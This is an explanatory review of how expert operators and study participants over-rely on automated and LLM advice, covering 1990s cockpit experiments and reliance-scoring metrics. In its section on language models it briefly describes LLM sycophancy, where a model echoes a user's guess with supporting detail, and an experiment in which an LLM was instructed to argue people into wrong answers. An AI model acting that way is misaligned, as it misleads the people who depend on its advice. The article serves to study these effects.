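# Over-reliance on AI advice by expert operators in safety-critical work, and how to measure it

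## What over-reliance on AI advice is and why checking fails

A person over-relies on AI advice when they follow wrong advice, or leave it unchecked, and could have done better. This matters most in safety-critical work, where pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and clinicians keep hazardous processes within limits. Many of them use decision-support tools, which inform or advise them but leave them the authority to decide. Some recent tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language.

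Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began studying over-reliance on autopilots, alarms and navigation systems decades before LLMs. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention the opposite failure, in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

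### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

An operator relies on a tool when she acts on its recommendation or takes the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Whether this reliance is appropriate depends on whether the tool is correct.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

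The table follows the usual definitions, as set out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers. A controller with ten seconds to act and no other source of information may follow wrong advice because he has no better option, which is not necessarily over-reliance. An investigator therefore has to know both whether the advice was wrong and how the person would have done without it. Researchers have several formulas for scoring reliance, and all of them need a record of decisions.

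Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a tool shape trust, and trust shapes an intention to use the tool, which the person acts on only if circumstances allow. An operator short of time may therefore follow an aid she distrusts, or fail to switch on one she trusts.

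In studies of older automation, people's trust in a system was, on average, only weakly related to their use of it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that measured both how much participants said they trusted an automated system and how often they used it or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Trust ratings predicted where people looked somewhat better (a correlation of −0.31, with more trusting people looking less), but that average rests on three correlations from two studies, one of which had six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the journal version of the review, report that higher reliability raised trust ratings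 twice as fast as it raised use.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation in its experiment: scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with following the AI system's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation. A questionnaire can therefore give some indication of who tends to follow advice. It still does not measure over-reliance, because following advice is a fault only when the advice is wrong, and the questionnaire does not record when that happens.

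People can report low trust in AI and still rely on it heavily. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, but they turned to AI readily, in part because approaching a human expert was socially harder. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in students' behaviour in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an LLM instructed to argue for a set answer. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. They later rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. In the fifth conversation, they still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with the roughly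 40% that the researchers expected from chance switching on questions where students had been unsure. The 61% includes switches to correct answers, since the model was right in about half of those last conversations, but it shows that a low rating is a poor predictor of what someone will do next.

### Why attention moves away from a reliable aid

A faulty aid can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. For example, a diagnostic aid in a chemical plant might attribute a leak to the line from pump A, and the operator might isolate pump A even though the flow meter readings implicate pump B. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. In a grid control room, a power line might approach its thermal limit without setting off an alarm because the alarm's threshold is badly chosen. The operator might then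 miss the developing overload even though the load figure has been on her screen for twenty minutes.

Two terms describe how people come to make such errors. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works, as when the grid operator stops glancing at the load figures. Automation bias is using an automated cue as a substitute for examining the other evidence, as when the plant operator relies on the diagnosis instead of the flow meters. She may be fully attentive to the aid, and may even have glanced at the meters but given them too little weight. Either can lead to omission errors, so an investigator cannot tell from an error count which one was the cause.

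*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the standard account of how complacency and bias are related. It attributes both to how people divide their attention.

1. The aid is usually right, and the operator comes to expect it to be right.
2. Other tasks compete for her attention: a telephone call, a work permit, an alarm on another unit. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under this kind of multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task.
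3. She moves her attention to the tasks that plainly need her, and away from the raw data behind the aid's advice.
4. Nothing happens. Either the aid made no error, or it made one that had no visible consequence.
5. The quiet spell confirms her expectation, and she checks still less.

Noticing an error can break the loop and make her pay attention again. Until then, each round looks like a good use of her time and often is one.

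Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and they found that training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. The account suggests that this is because expertise helps an operator recognise a wrong diagnosis once she examines it, but does not by itself prompt her to examine it, and more hours with an aid that seldom errs mostly give her more error-free cases. Their evidence came from conventional automation, including the cockpit experiments of the 1990s. Research on newer AI advice adds little about experts so far, since 20 of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis had novices as participants.

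### What a check costs and when it pays

Skipping a check can be sensible. A check takes time, and when advice is usually right most checks find nothing. Four quantities decide whether one is worth making:

- p, the chance that the advice is wrong
- d, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss if a wrong recommendation goes through
- c, the cost of the check, in the same unit as L

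Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the operator pays c every time, and she still suffers the loss when the advice is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, and that simplifies to:

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose a tool that helps controllers re-sequence traffic gives wrong advice once in 500 cases (p = 0.002), a check catches four errors in five (d = 0.8), and a missed error causes a total of 600 minutes of delay across the affected flights (L = 600). A check then prevents an average of p × d × L = 0.002 × 0.8 × 600 = 0.96 minutes of delay. If a minute of the controller's time counts the same as a minute of delay, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about one minute.

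How long a check is worth making depends heavily on the stakes. A loss a hundred times as large would justify a check of an hour and a half. It also depends on whether checks do harm. If one check in a hundred leads the controller to reject correct advice, and each such error loses 60 minutes, the benefit falls by about 0.6 minutes, which leaves about 22 seconds for the check itself. The inequality also doesn't account for the fact that the controller spends c immediately, in the middle of a busy shift, while L falls later and mostly on other people.

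An operator who checks as often as she should will therefore still let some wrong advice through. On this view, complacency means checking less often than the stakes and the error rate warrant. An accident does not prove complacency, so an investigator has to estimate the four quantities before concluding that an operator was complacent.

The operator also has to estimate them, and p is the hardest to estimate. If the true rate is one error in 500, an operator who has received 300 pieces of advice has about a 55% chance of having seen no errors. If she has seen none and estimates p from her own experience, she will put it at zero, which implies that no check is worth making. But 300 clean cases are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as about 1%, at which a check in the traffic example would be worth nearly five minutes.

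Her record also contains less evidence about the AI's reliability than it appears to, because she can learn from an error only if it is discovered. If she checks one recommendation in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those, she will find about one error per 6,250 recommendations, unless the consequences of other errors reveal them. As she checks less, she finds fewer of the errors that might prompt her to check more.

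Jones and colleagues tested the role of such feedback, though with students and an LLM instead of operators and an alarm. When students were not told the correct answers, a model that had been right four times in a row was about as persuasive in the next conversation as one that had been wrong four times in a row (90% and 89%). A later experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with high confidence, and on which the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% gave in to the model with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Students also tended to rely heavily on the model at first, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of error.

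However, Patton notes that people often underestimate an automated system's reliability, which amounts to setting p too high. This finding may not apply to very rare errors. If users get feedback, they will usually see an aid that is right 80% of the time make a mistake within a dozen trials, and they may remember its failures better than its successes. An aid that errs once in 500 cases can go a whole season without a visible mistake.

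### What changes when the adviser is a language model

A conventional alarm watches for a defined event, and engineers can measure how often it misses that event and how often it gives a false alarm. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLMs differ from such alarms in ways that make over-reliance more likely and harder to measure. Some of these differences have experimental support, while others are reasonable inferences about operators. The inequality helps show where each difference would have an effect.

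**Fluency** is the best tested of the differences. An LLM can state an invented fact in the same confident prose as a true one, so the reader can tell little about p from the text. In the experiment with 420 students, a conversation with the model moved 42% of them to a wrong answer, while a bare statement of the same answer moved 17%. Jones and colleagues also compared an LLM with human advisers, using participants recruited online. The human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. For the LLM, the figures were 78% and 63%. The LLM's smaller gap is what one would expect if fluent text covers up weak arguments, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. A bigger reservation is that the model was instructed to persuade, which a tool in a control room would not be. Conversation also adds length,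 reasons and replies to objections, so the experiment does not isolate fluency.

Smaller features of the text also affect reliance. Some controlled studies summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that expressions of uncertainty change how much people rely on an LLM, and that access to sources may help them spot incorrect answers. Citations can also raise trust even when the cited material only weakly supports the answer.

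An LLM has no single error rate for an operator to learn, because it can be asked almost anything and a single answer may contain ten statements of which nine are right. A model that has summarised maintenance logs correctly all month may do badly on an unusual valve line-up. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such versatility can create an illusion of competence in every field. It is plausible that this leads trained operators to carry their confidence over from easy questions to hard ones, but it would take an experiment on operators to establish it.

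**Errors that vary with wording.** Given the same sensor readings, a conventional alarm responds the same way each time, and an engineer can replay the case. An LLM may answer differently when two operators describe the same fault in different words, so an operator who has checked one answer knows less than she thinks about the next. Leading questions are a particular risk because LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. An operator who asks whether the leak is at pump A may get her own guess back with supporting detail that makes it harder to recognize as a guess. The effect on checking in real control rooms is, again, an inference.

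An operator who doubts a conventional diagnosis looks at the instruments, but when she doubts an LLM's answer, the easiest thing to do is ask the LLM to explain it. If the model has misread a procedure, its explanation may rest on the same misreading, in which case its agreement with the answer is almost no evidence that the answer is right. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, experiments on AI advice show that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions that person and system reach together, and that their value depends on the effort of using them. These results lend the concern some support, but they are about explanations in general. It is plausible, but not established, that operators are misled because the answer and the explanation come from the same source.

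If the check relies on the same source as the advice, that would lower d, the share of errors the check catches. If asking the model to justify itself catches one error in ten instead of four in five, the check in the traffic example is worth about seven seconds of the operator's time, less than it takes to read the reply. Opening the procedure or reading the flow meter takes longer, but it gives the operator evidence that did not pass through the model.

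## Pilots and students with a fallible aid: the cockpit experiments of the 1990s

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments to see whether people check an automated aid that is usually right against the instruments. Some participants were students and others were professional pilots. The aids were all conventional systems that announced events and recommended responses, not language models. Because the researchers controlled both the advice and the other evidence on the display, they knew when the advice was wrong and what a participant could have seen by looking.

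### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the full set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each of 80 undergraduates worked alone at a screen with four panels. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on an aircraft symbol, which took constant attention. Another showed a map, and the student had to press the matching button when the aircraft passed a red or blue waypoint. A third held four gauges. When one went into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press its button, and when three did so at once, the correct response was to press a reset button. For half the students, the fourth panel held an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

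The session contained 100 events over a little more than an hour. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. On six it gave no message, so students could make omission errors, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so they could make commission errors. The experimenters told the aided students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards, all of these students remembered that the gauges were accurate.

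Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, or 65%. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% of them followed every one. (A sentence in Skitka's report credits the aided group with 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, which doesn't match its own count of misses. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the 1999 paper, gives the 41% error rate.)

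The 41% would be hard to interpret without the unaided group. Students might have missed those events because the gauges were hard to read, the joystick took up their attention, or they were tired after forty minutes. But the unaided students had the same gauges, joystick and session length and missed almost nothing, so the aid must have caused nearly all the misses. Commission errors can't be compared this way, because a student without an aid has no false instruction to follow. Researchers can instead judge these errors against the gauges, which the students knew to be right.

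### Why the aid still raised the average score

The abstract of the 1999 paper has the unaided students outperforming the aided ones, while the NASA report has the aided students ahead by five events in 100. The two statements fit together if the first refers to the events on which the aid failed. The figures in Skitka's report break down like this:

| Type of event | Number | Score with the aid | Score without it | Difference |
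|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid gave no message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The 6 in the third row is inferred from the unaided group's total, which only adds up if those students got full marks for not following the aid's instructions, even though they received none. The scoring is also more lenient in the second row than in the first. Any response to an unannounced event counted, even a wrong one, but on the 88 ordinary events the student had to press the right button. That probably explains why unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events and only 82% on the ordinary ones. It also suggests that the aid helped largely by telling students which button to press, since unaided students seem to have noticed most events.

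The aid raised the students' score by about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and lowered it by about half a response per event when it was wrong. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have lowered their total score only if it erred on more than about 20% of events. But this average weights all events equally. If each student error on the twelve events where the aid was wrong had counted 1.8 times as much as an error on the others, the aid's advantage would have disappeared.

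In real work the two kinds of event are unlikely to be equally important. Skitka points out that designers cannot program an aid for every contingency. An aid is therefore more likely to fail in unusual situations, some of which are also the most dangerous. A plant could install a diagnostic aid, record fewer operator errors in total, and still become worse at catching the one fault that the aid's designers did not foresee. A trial that reports only the joint performance of person and tool would not reveal this. The investigator has to score the cases where the aid is wrong separately, and needs to know how people do on the same cases without the aid.

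The students' aid was wrong about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than anyone would accept in a cockpit. A more reliable aid would help more on average, but its users would rarely see it fail and could well miss more than 41% of its errors.

### Did they look at the gauges?

Excessive trust in the aid does not explain the students' errors well. The aid announced 94% of events and was right in 94% of its instructions, but students estimated both figures at about 82%. By their own estimate, nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and a glance at another part of the same screen would almost certainly have shown them whether an instruction was right. But they lost nothing by skipping this check, since they received course credit for taking part.

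Errors correlated more strongly with a feeling that the aid had taken over the job. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44). The 39 students filled in the questionnaire after the session, so the cause could run either way. For example, a student who noticed an error by the aid would probably rate it lower.

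Students with the aid were not significantly better with the joystick than unaided students, and they rated the whole session as no easier. Under the standard account of complacency, the aided students would have shifted their attention to the manual task and done better at it. Some of the saved attention may have gone unused, although joystick scores varied enough that a small gain could have been missed.

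Skitka tested whether people who obey a false instruction have skipped the gauges or have read them but given them less weight. In a written scenario given to 70 students, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly went with the more reliable source. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer).

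Skitka concludes that commission errors arise mainly because people do not look at the other information available. The evidence is indirect, since students reading a scenario have all the facts in front of them and do not have to operate a joystick. The average also hides differences between students, whose scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, with some leaning towards the gauges and others towards the computer. A later experiment lends the conclusion some support, because pilots do seem to give weight to a contradiction once they have found it. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots who met conflicting information took longer over their diagnosis and checked more. Under time pressure, pilots searched less thoroughly and reached fewer correct diagnoses.

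In another scenario, students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when only the computer or only the gauges indicated a problem. They tended to follow whichever source recommended the shutdown, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The false instructions in the flight task also called for action, so part of the 65% may reflect a preference for action that has little to do with computers. An investigator can test for this by planting some errors that recommend doing nothing.

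### Pilots and a false engine fire

Professional pilots might behave differently from students. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment with pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which electronic displays have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The flights included automation failures in which pilots could make omission errors. The crew-alerting system, which displays messages about the engines, also gave one false warning of an engine fire.

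While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them that a real fire would show up on five other indicators. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

The shutdown is hard to defend as caution. The pilots' own rule already accounted for the fact that ignoring a real fire could be disastrous, and under that rule they should have left the engine alone. They wrote how they thought a pilot should decide, which would have been a poor guide to what they did. A survey asking pilots whether they verify warnings has the same weakness.

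Every pilot in this experiment had the automation, so the result does not show how much the automation added to the error rate. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The difference suggests that automation can change the decisions of professionals as well as students. But a shutdown was an error only if the engine should have stayed on, so an investigator would need to know the engine's condition before counting mistakes.

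### Remembering cues that were never there

When explaining the shutdown afterward, many pilots cited several indicators that they remembered confirming the fire. The simulator had not displayed those indicators. Mosier calls this phantom memory and reports it from both the 1998 experiment and a follow-up published in 2001.

Her explanation is that experienced pilots know what an engine fire looks like, so they expect the other signs and may see them when they are not there. The pilots may also never have looked, and when asked for their reasons, filled the gap with the signs that normally go with a fire. The difference matters for prevention, since a reminder to look would not help a pilot who had looked and misread the display. A pilot's own account could not show which had happened, but a record of eye movements could help.

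False memories of this kind are a serious problem for anyone who studies over-reliance through interviews or incident reports. Suppose a pilot tells an investigator that she shut down the engine because of the warning together with a high temperature reading and a fire light. If the investigator believes her, he will classify the event as a sensible response to several faulty indications. But if the warning was the only indication, she made a commission error. Asking her to be frank will not help, because she already believes what she is saying. People mostly misremember having had better reasons than they did, so a count of commission errors based on their accounts will tend to be too low.

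Mosier cites an earlier study of incident reports in which pilots who had dealt with equipment problems tended to describe checking and cross-checking their indicators to reach a diagnosis. They may well have done so, but the pilots in the simulator would have described their decision in much the same way, even though the confirming indicators did not exist.

Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, uses accident and incident studies from the past two decades to argue that automation bias and complacency are becoming major barriers to progress in flight-deck safety. Such studies may understate the problem where they depend on what crews recall. An investigator can guard against this by first establishing from recorded data what the displays showed, and then comparing this with the crew's account. With an LLM, the equivalent would be a log of the question, the exact answer and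 any source the operator opened, although this could not show what the operator read or noticed.

### What the researchers tried as a remedy

In the 1998 experiment, the researchers varied how far they held pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and it does not establish that feeling accountable caused the checking. More careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. To use the finding, an airline would also need a way to make pilots feel accountable, and the one attempt in this experiment had no clear effect.

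A second pilot seems a more promising safeguard. Skitka's team tested this idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same task as in the first experiment, again with six unannounced events and six false instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

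Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the researchers would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large, though they could have overlooked a gain of half an event. The second student evidently did not act as an independent check. Both students saw the same silent aid, and each could leave the monitoring to the aid or to their partner. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to help.

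The same experiment compared three sets of instructions. The experimenters told the first group that they could verify the aid's advice, and the second that they must. They told the third group that they must verify it too, but also explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids and described the two kinds of error that result. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six false instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the same difference between the two kinds of error.

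A likely reason for the split is that a false instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas an unannounced event gives her no prompt. To catch it she has to keep scanning the gauges, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. The trained students still followed 43% of the false instructions, so the benefit was limited even for commission errors. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show whether the effect would last through months of work with an aid that is rarely wrong.

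Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect. The word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so it did not help them decide which ones to check. A warning about possible model mistakes that appears under every LLM answer has the same limitation.

The evidence on crews is thinner for pilots. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation at NASA Ames in which professional crews still made these errors. It shows that a second pilot does not eliminate automation bias, but because no pilots flew alone for comparison, it does not show how much a second pilot reduces the bias.

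## How reliance is scored: an experiment with 400 people and LLM advice

Skitka's students did not report their own reading of the gauges before the aid gave its instruction. When a student followed a false instruction, the researchers could not tell whether she had abandoned a correct judgement or had never formed one. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoided this problem by having each of 400 participants answer every question twice, first alone and then after reading advice from an LLM.

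The participants were online crowdworkers in the United States, not expert operators, and the researchers chose tasks that needed no special knowledge. Two of the four questions were five-option logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For the other two, participants estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans a glass jar held. They earned a bonus for correct answers at both stages, but it averaged only seven cents, so the stakes were far lower than in a control room.

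The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced GPT model. The researchers generated good and bad advice beforehand and randomly chose which a participant would see. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. That is too inaccurate for a tool in real use, but it gave the researchers many chances to see how people respond to wrong advice.

### A score for each kind of mistake

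Bo and colleagues adapted two scores from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person held firm.

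Each score runs from 0 to 1. A low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and a low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

Researchers need the first answer because people can agree with an AI system without relying on it. A radiologist who reports the same fracture as the software may have seen the fracture herself. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because the record doesn't show which one the person relied on.

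Many experiments use cruder measures. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. None of these figures separates good reliance from bad. Ten of the papers use relative AI reliance.

### How an unchanged 85% can hide lost judgements

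Suppose a plant tests a diagnostic tool on 200 past faults, each with two possible causes. For each fault, an operator gives a diagnosis, sees the tool's diagnosis and then gives a final one. Operators never change a diagnosis that matches the tool's.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | What the operators did | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | Kept their answer | 130 |
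| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept their answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 32 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Held firm in 8 | 8 |
| All | | 200 | | 170 |

Relative AI reliance is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. The operators were right in 150 cases on their own (75%), and the tool was right in 170 (85%). The final answers were also right in 170 cases. If the operators had made the right choice every time they and the tool disagreed, they would have been right in 190 cases (95%).

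Accuracy rose from 75% to 85% with the tool, which a manager would reasonably call a success, but the operators also gave up 12 correct diagnoses. Their checking added nothing to accuracy, because they caught eight of the tool's errors but refused eight of its correct recommendations. They would have scored the same 85% by copying the tool every time.

Very different behaviour can produce the same total. Had the operators held firm in all 20 cases of wrong advice but accepted only 20 of the 40 useful corrections, they would again have finished with 170 right answers. An accuracy of 85% is therefore compatible with any relative self-reliance from 0 to 1. A formula shows why:

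**final accuracy = both right + (only the person right × relative self-reliance) + (only the advice right × relative AI reliance)**

In the example, the total is 0.65 + (0.10 × 0.4) + (0.20 × 0.8) = 0.85. Relative self-reliance counts half as much as relative AI reliance because cases where only the person was right are half as common. As a tool improves, these cases usually become even rarer, so over-reliance affects the total even less.

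Errors also become harder to study as they become rarer. A score of 0.4 based on only 20 cases is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. A tool that seldom errs might give no wrong advice in 200 decisions, so researchers plant errors, as they did in a trial with doctors in Lahore.

### What the three interventions did

One group in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw plain advice, which recommended an answer and explained it in a few sentences. The other three groups saw altered versions:

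- Reliance Disclaimer added a fixed sentence reminding the reader to verify the information.
- Uncertainty Highlighting coloured the words to which the model had assigned a low probability, in pink or in a stronger red.
- Implicit Answer argued for an answer without stating it. On the jar questions, it left out the last step of the calculation.

On the logic questions, the groups made these errors when their first answer differed from the advice:

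| Version of the advice | Followed unhelpful advice (over-reliance) | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Reliance Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertainty Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Implicit Answer | 37% | 42% |

Uncertainty Highlighting and Implicit Answer clearly reduced over-reliance. Participants in those groups also rejected correct advice more often, by 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

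The disclaimer had the best results, with fewer errors of both kinds. Bo and colleagues combine the two in an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the acceptance rate for helpful advice by the acceptance rate for unhelpful advice. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only significant improvement in the ratio (p = 0.04). But the evidence is weak. The researchers report 36 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about two of them would be expected to fall below 0.05 if no intervention had any effect. The disclaimer also did not improve the ratio on the jar questions. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues suspect that regular users would learn to ignore it. Skitka's "Verify" prompt made no difference over a much longer session.

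In the table, "unhelpful" covers more than lost correct answers. With five options, a participant and the model can give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues count only a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Participants began with the right answer on only 36% of the logic questions, so cases with two different wrong answers may make up half or more of the total. The 56% is therefore not the share of correct answers that people abandoned.

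None of the interventions significantly changed final accuracy. Across all groups it was 46%, below the roughly 50% participants would have scored by copying the advice. They would have scored 62% by always choosing the correct side when they and the LLM disagreed.

Across all four groups, participants' confidence on the logic questions rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. An investigator who asked participants how sure they were and took rising confidence as a sign of sound judgement would have been misled.

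### Weight of advice

An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so the two scores need a definition of switching. Researchers usually begin with the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)**

A weight of 0 means the person kept her first estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the advice in full. Suppose a participant guesses that the jar holds 300 chickpeas, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400. The weight is (400 − 300) ÷ (500 − 300) = 0.5. The real jar held 403, so moving halfway would have been almost perfect, although the first guess and the advice were each wrong by about 100. The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the estimate, but a researcher also needs the true value to judge whether that influence was deserved.

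Bo and colleagues classed advice as good or bad by whether following it would have improved the participant's first estimate. They then had to decide how far an estimate must move towards the advice to count as reliance. Participants moved at least slightly towards the advice in 80% of trials, more than halfway in 61%, and almost all the way in 33%. With plain advice, participants over-relied, meaning they relied on bad advice, in 85% of cases by the loosest definition and in 32% by the strictest.

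The definition of reliance also affects which interventions seem to work. By the loosest definition, Implicit Answer cut reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut reliance on good advice from 91% to 67%. If reliance means moving more than halfway toward the advice, participants in that group relied on good and bad advice equally often, at 45% each. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the drop in reliance on good advice from 80% to 45%, which looks too high for a change of that size.) The missing calculation seems to have discouraged people from using the advice, whether it was good or bad. Uncertainty Highlighting reduced full adoption of good advice from 47% to 30%.

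The formula can produce extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate, because it then divides by a small number. One participant guessed 600, read advice of 544 and answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped values above 5 or below −5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast and clips the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1.

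Such choices can reverse a ranking. In that experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.38 for an enterprise AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. When the researchers estimated one weight from all the forecasts together, the enterprise AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, and the other two had 0.55 each. This is likely because large gaps between forecast and advice have more influence on a pooled estimate. Anyone testing a tool for forecasting traffic or plant load should therefore choose the scoring rule before seeing the data.

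### Telling good advice from bad

A person can reject more wrong advice in two ways. She can become better at recognising it, or she can simply accept less advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person and an AI system disagree. Accepting right advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. The two rates yield two measures:

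- sensitivity: **d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**
- bias: **c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

The plant operators accepted 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Their d′ is 0.59 and their c is −0.55, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong but a strong tendency to accept both. Suppose the plant adds a warning that makes them more cautious but teaches them nothing about faults, so c rises to 0 and d′ stays the same. They would accept about 62% of the right advice and 38% of the wrong advice.

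| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 | about 8 |
| Right advice rejected (of 40) | 8 | about 15 |
| Final accuracy | 85% | about 83.5% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.60 |

Reporting only the first row would make the warning look like a cure for over-reliance. The appropriate reliance ratio also rises, even though the operators have become no better at judging advice, so a higher ratio does not prove better judgement.

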